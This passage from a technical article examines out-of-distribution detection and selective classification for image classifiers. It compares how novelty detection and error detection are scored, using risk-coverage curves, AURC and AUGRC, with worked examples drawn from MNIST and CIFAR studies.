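Correlated inputs break the guarantee in another way. Suppose a camera takes 20 nearly identical frames of each of 50 digits, and the operator uses all 1,000 frames to set a threshold for a 1% false alarm rate. The ten highest scores probably all come from one digit. A new digit then causes a false alarm if it outscores all 50 calibration digits, and the chance of that is 1 in 51, or about 2%. The false alarms also come in bursts, since a detector that flags one frame of a digit usually flags the other 19.

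P-values computed from the same calibration set are dependent, even when the inputs are independent. Bates and colleagues show that this raises the false-alarm rate of Fisher's test, which combines the p-values of a whole batch to decide whether it contains any novel inputs. When the calibration set is large and the batch is three times its size, a test with an intended false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of 20.5%. For one calibration set in ten, the rate is about 72% or more. Their corrected cut-off restores the 5% rate only on average over calibration sets.

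## Detecting novelty and avoiding wrong answers

Up to this point, a false alarm has been any in-distribution input that the detector flags. But if the flagged input is a sloppy 7 that the classifier reads as a 1, the alarm prevents a mistake. Flagging novel inputs and withholding wrong answers are different aims, and they conflict when the classifier misreads a digit:

| Input | Classifier's label | To flag novel inputs | To withhold wrong answers |
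|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Right | Accept | Accept |
| Digit | Wrong | Accept | Flag |
| Letter | Wrong | Flag | Flag |
| Letter | Right | Impossible | Impossible |

In practice, the digits a classifier misreads can outnumber the letters it receives. Hendrycks and Gimpel's MNIST network misread 1.69% of its test digits. If it receives 9,900 digits and 100 letters, it gives about 167 wrong answers for digits and 100 for letters. A perfect novelty detector, with an AUROC of 1, would stop only the wrong answers for letters, or 37% of the total.

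A shifted image, such as a digit photographed in poor light, shows a class the classifier was trained on but comes from a different source than the training images. The classifier may still label it correctly, so flagging it could discard a correct answer.

### Risk and coverage

A selective classifier labels an input only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Its coverage is the share of inputs it labels, and its risk is the share of those labels that are wrong. Any label given to a novel input counts as an error. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold varies.

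In the earlier example with ten images, suppose the classifier misreads the digit with a novelty score of 0.40 and reads the other four digits correctly. The five images with the lowest scores are four digits and one character, so the risk at 50% coverage is 1/5, or 20%. At full coverage, the classifier is wrong about all five characters and one digit, so the risk is 60%. If it had read that digit correctly, the ROC curve would be the same, but the risk at full coverage would be 50%. A random detector's expected risk equals the overall error rate at every coverage.

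Wang, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Safer Classification by Synthesis*, used this curve for the MNIST and Omniglot experiment. They trained a convolutional image classifier on MNIST and tested it on MNIST digits together with 31,460 Omniglot images, which made up 76% of the test set. They had removed Omniglot characters that a person would read as digits. They considered ROC analysis less suitable because it ignores classification accuracy, and contrasted their approach with the ROC curves in Kliger and Fleishman's paper from about the same time.

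On MNIST alone, the network could accept about 90% of the images without making a mistake. Wang and colleagues expected the risk on the mixed set to stay near zero until coverage passed 24%, the share of images that were digits. But the network assigned the highest possible confidence, 1, to 5,644 images, and 343 of them were Omniglot characters. No stricter threshold was available to separate these images, so the risk never fell below 0.061.

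### The same result on a ROC curve

The mix of 24% and 76% is consistent with a test set that includes all 10,000 MNIST test images. The detector therefore accepted 53% of the digits (5,301) and 1.1% of the Omniglot characters (343). This corresponds to a point on the ROC curve with a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-alarm rate of 47%.

If a detector accepts a share a of the in-distribution inputs and a share b of the novel ones, and the classifier mislabels a share e of the accepted in-distribution inputs, then

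risk = (πb + (1 − π)ae) / (πb + (1 − π)a)

where π is the base rate. With a = 0.530, b = 0.0109, e = 0 and π = 0.76, the risk is 0.061. If only 1% of inputs were Omniglot characters, the same network and threshold would have a risk of about 0.02%. This assumes that the network read every accepted digit correctly. The published risk, which is rounded, would also fit up to four misread digits, and four would raise the 0.02% to about 0.1%.

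The lowest risk of 6.1% therefore depends heavily on a test set in which three of every four images are novel. With that mix, even a perfect detector and a perfect classifier would have a risk of 52% at 50% coverage, because digits make up less than half of the test set. The ROC point doesn't depend on the mix, and also shows how many digits the network rejected, whereas the coverage of 13.6% combines rejected digits with rejected characters.

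The ROC point would be the same, however, if the network had misread every digit it accepted. The risk-coverage curve would show that failure, but a risk of 6.1% alone doesn't show whether the mistakes are accepted characters or misread digits. Wang and colleagues found the cause by counting the characters. They conclude that such networks are "easily fooled" by unfamiliar images. That description is harsh for a network that rejects 98.9% of them, though to do so it also rejects almost half the digits.

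### A generator for each digit

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues trained ten generative models, one for each digit. Model k turns a short list of random numbers z into an image G(k, z) of that digit. To classify an image x, a program searches for the list that brings each model's output as close as possible to x:

distance(k) = min over z of ‖x − G(k, z)‖

The program chooses the digit with the smallest distance and uses that distance as the novelty score. This is similar to comparing the input with the nearest training image, but the input can also match digits that the models generate and that aren't in the training set. The ordinary network had accepted one Omniglot character with top confidence, but that character's distance to the closest generated image was about ten times that of a typical digit. With this score, the risk on the mixed test set fell to zero at low coverage.

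The method classifies digits less accurately than the ordinary network. It labelled 97.81% of the MNIST test digits correctly with one kind of generative model and 98.35% with another, and at high coverage the ordinary network made fewer mistakes. Some errors occurred because the model for one digit could produce images resembling another, as when the model for 8 produced something close to a 5. Wang and colleagues then combined the two systems, using the generative models to select which images to accept and the ordinary network to label them. The combination's risk was no higher than the ordinary network's at any coverage.

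This evidence comes from small images of digits. Also, a more accurate generative model isn't necessarily a better detector. Li and colleagues, who argue that detectors measure the wrong things, give an example in which in-distribution numbers follow a bell curve with mean 0 and novel numbers follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the in-distribution numbers scores a number as more novel the farther it is from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is about 0.855. A very bad model, centred far below 0, scores larger numbers as more novel and reaches 0.921.

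They found the same conflict in ImageNet features, where detection steadily improved as they made a model of the features less accurate. Those tests used likelihoods, while Wang and colleagues measured the distance to a generated image, so the results don't contradict the MNIST experiment. But they make it doubtful that better image generation alone would extend that experiment's success to photographs.

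### Judging monitors by the mistakes they stop

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, go further than Wang and colleagues by arguing that novelty is the wrong target. They study runtime monitors, components that reject unsafe predictions while a network is in use. They define a model's scope as the inputs it labels correctly, and a perfect monitor rejects everything outside that scope. Researchers can evaluate a monitor this way with standard datasets, because they already have the true labels and can compute the model's predictions.

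One difficulty in testing out-of-distribution detection is that nobody can say exactly where a distribution ends. In one experiment, brightening CIFAR-10 photographs in steps reduced a network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and finally 37.9%. A test has to set the boundary at one of these steps. If it counts the photographs on which the network is 80.4% accurate as out-of-distribution, a detector with a perfect score will discard about four right answers for every wrong one.

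Guérin and colleagues tested whether detecting out-of-distribution inputs also stops wrong answers. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN as training sets and paired each with nine out-of-distribution test sets: three with new classes, three with image changes such as blur, and three with adversarial images. With two networks per training set, this gave 54 scenarios. They simulated a perfect detector by using the true labels for which inputs were out of distribution. In the 18 scenarios with new classes, the detector stopped a median of less than 93% of wrong answers. The shares were lower still for changed and adversarial images.

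The 93% depends on the classifiers' accuracy and the mix of inputs. If there are as many novel images as familiar ones, and the error rate on familiar images is e, a perfect novelty detector stops 1/(1 + e) of the wrong answers, which is 93% when e is 7.5%. If novel inputs are rarer in practice, the share can be much lower, as with the 37% above. The result proves that good novelty detection isn't enough for safety, but it can't show which of two imperfect detectors is better.

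Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors and found that the ranking for detecting out-of-distribution inputs differed from the ranking for catching classification errors. One monitor, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the features of the training images and rejects any input outside them. It caught the largest share of classification errors but not the largest share of out-of-distribution inputs. However, the comparison pools all 54 scenarios, and only a third of them involve new classes, so the rankings might agree better in those scenarios alone. For most of the monitors, they also used the threshold that worked best on the test data, which an operator couldn't know in advance.

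The distinction is now also used in safety engineering. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on camera-based aircraft landing systems, adopts it and describes out-of-distribution detection as at best a rough proxy for model errors.

### One score for the classifier and its detector

An AUROC can also measure error detection, with the classifier's mistakes as the positive group. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that a method can raise this AUROC by making the classifier worse. Some detection methods change how the classifier is trained, so the methods are scored on different sets of mistakes. A worse classifier may add mistakes that are easy to detect, and the AUROC can then rise.

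They recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which averages the risk over all levels of coverage. A lower AURC is better, and a method can lower it by preventing mistakes or by detecting them. They used it to compare methods from several research fields on ordinary test images, corrupted images, unseen subtypes of trained classes, and new classes. No published method beat simple softmax scores across all four.

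The table shows their AURCs for a large pretrained network trained on CIFAR-100:

| Test images | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 test images | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Unseen subtypes of trained classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| With CIFAR-10 as novel | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| With TinyImageNet as novel | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| With SVHN house numbers as novel | 45.6% | 47.0% |

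The Mahalanobis score did better on two of the three novel datasets and worse on everything else. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that methods designed for novelty detection outperform others mainly when the new classes are far from the trained ones. The results in this table don't fit that pattern neatly, because the Mahalanobis score did better on CIFAR-10, which is near, and worse on the house numbers. The softmax score also needs to be computed with enough numerical precision. For a similar network on CIFAR-10, using 64-bit instead of 32-bit numbers raised its AUROC for detecting errors from 85.9% to 94.9%.

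*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that the AURC gives too much weight to the most confident mistakes. Suppose a classifier gives ten answers, one of them wrong. If the wrong answer is the most confident, the risks at the ten levels of coverage are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on to 1/10, and the AURC is their average, 0.293. Moving the wrong answer to second place lowers the AURC by 0.1, but moving it from ninth place to tenth lowers it by only 0.011.

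An alternative measure, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), divides the number of accepted mistakes by the number of all inputs, accepted or not, before averaging over coverage. Each place in the ranking then counts equally, at 0.01 in the example. In a comparison of 13 confidence scores, using AUGRC substantially changed the rankings on five of six datasets. Some disagreement about which detector is best therefore comes from the choice of summary measure, even when everyone agrees to count wrong answers.

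### Rules that combine novelty and error

Instead of choosing between the aims, a system can weigh a possible misreading against possible novelty for each input. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) assigns a cost c to withholding an answer for an in-distribution input and a cost d to accepting a novel one. If e(x) is the chance that the label is wrong given that x is in-distribution, the best rule withholds the answer when

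(1 − c − d) × e(x) + d × p_novel(x)/p_in(x) > c

Suppose c is 0.1 and d is 0.4. A clear digit with e(x) = 0.02 and a density ratio of 0.01 scores 0.014, so the system accepts it. A smudged digit with the same ratio but e(x) = 0.3 scores 0.154, and a letter shaped like a 7, with e(x) = 0.02 and a ratio of 0.5, scores 0.21. The system withholds its answers for the smudged digit and the letter. It might accept the letter if it used only a softmax score, or the smudged digit if it used only a novelty score.

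The density ratio is unknown in practice, and the best rule may also depend on the base rate of novel inputs. *SCOD* (2024) compares two versions of the problem. The best rule depends on the base rate if the system must accept a fixed share of all inputs, as in Wang and colleagues' definition of coverage, but not if it must accept a fixed share of in-distribution inputs. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) extends the approach to shifted images of trained classes and treats out-of-distribution detection as a weak form of the same task.

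A system can also use two scores with separate thresholds and accept an input only if it passes both. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, evaluate such systems with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Here precision is the share of accepted inputs that are in-distribution and correctly labelled, and recall is the share of in-distribution inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly.

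For a network trained on CIFAR-100, improving the training method raised F1 more than adding a second novelty score to the softmax score. Adding the best of many such scores raised F1 from 57.0% to 59.2% on far novel inputs, but only from 67.4% to 67.7% on near ones. With the softmax score alone, the improved training method raised F1 to 61.4% on far inputs and 70.7% on near ones, and it also raised the classifier's accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%.

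The best F1 with two thresholds can't be lower than with one, because a threshold set low enough has no effect. But this is guaranteed only for the thresholds that are best on the test data. Li, Sha and colleagues also chose thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the novel set and then tested them with MNIST. F1 was 26.0% with two scores and 24.9% with the better single score. Choosing the two thresholds on MNIST would have given 31.9%, but most of the gain over 24.9% would have come from tuning on the test data.

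A small experiment suggests that novelty scores can harm error detection. Gogulapati (2026, *ShiftGuard*) trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tried to detect its 708 mistakes on the test images. The maximum softmax probability achieved an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.822 for the distance from the centre of the predicted class and 0.881 for a combination of softmax confidence, entropy and distance. The experiment used a single training run and one simple distance, so better distance scores might help.

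Gogulapati also measured how many answers each score could accept with a guaranteed limit on the risk. An operator can use labelled in-distribution images to calculate an upper bound on the risk at each threshold. He tested 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size, and wanted 95% confidence in all the bounds at once. Certifying a risk of at most 5% therefore required at least 171 accepted images, even with no mistakes among them. With 250 calibration images, neither the distance nor the combination that included it could meet the target. With 1,000, entropy could accept 84.8% of the test images and the three-part combination 80.6%. Like the conformal guarantee on false alarms, this guarantee doesn't extend to novel inputs.

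### Why researchers still test novelty separately

Novelty tests are still useful when wrong answers are also counted. Every label is wrong for an input from a new class, so flagging one always stops a mistake. Guérin and colleagues accept this but object that novelty tests leave out familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong. But an operator can measure those errors separately on labelled in-distribution data. New classes should have their own test because the classifier's accuracy on familiar images doesn't show how it will handle them.

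A right label for a shifted image may also be luck. The network labelled 37.9% of the brightest CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. If it recognised some of them and guessed at random among the ten classes for the rest, then it recognised 31% and guessed another 6.9% correctly, so about 18% of its right answers were luck. An evaluation that credits a monitor only for withholding wrong answers would penalise it for withholding those lucky guesses. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a prediction when the internal features that the model normally relies on are absent, even if the image looks valid and the output is confident.

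The argument from luck is weaker when accuracy remains high. Under the same assumption about guessing, luck would account for only about 3% of the right answers on the photographs with 80.4% accuracy, and rejecting all such images would discard many well-founded answers. Training a network to flag unfamiliar images can also make it worse at classifying shifted ones. When Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with Outlier Exposure, it detected most of the new classes they tested better than before, but its accuracy on shifted images of trained classes fell by more than 10%.

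A combined measure also hides which part of the system failed. Counting pairs, as for the AUROC, gives

AUGRC = e(1 − e)(1 − A) + e²/2

where e is the classifier's error rate and A is the AUROC for detecting its errors. A classifier with 10% errors and an A of 0.95 has an AUGRC of 0.0095. So does one with 5% errors and an A of 0.826. The first needs a better classifier and the second a better detector, but the combined score is the same. Jaeger and colleagues avoid part of this problem by leaving misclassified in-distribution images out when they test new classes.

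Separate measures can also be useful when they conflict. Li, Sha and colleagues compared two ways of training a CIFAR-100 network. One produced a slightly more accurate classifier that was better at detecting MNIST digits as novel but worse at ranking its own mistakes. The other network scored better on their combined measures. An operator who expects many unfamiliar images might still choose the first, but can do so only if the paper reports novelty detection and error detection separately. The operator can calculate the risk for any base rate of novel inputs from three figures taken at the same threshold: the share of in-distribution inputs accepted, the error rate among them, and the share of novel inputs accepted.
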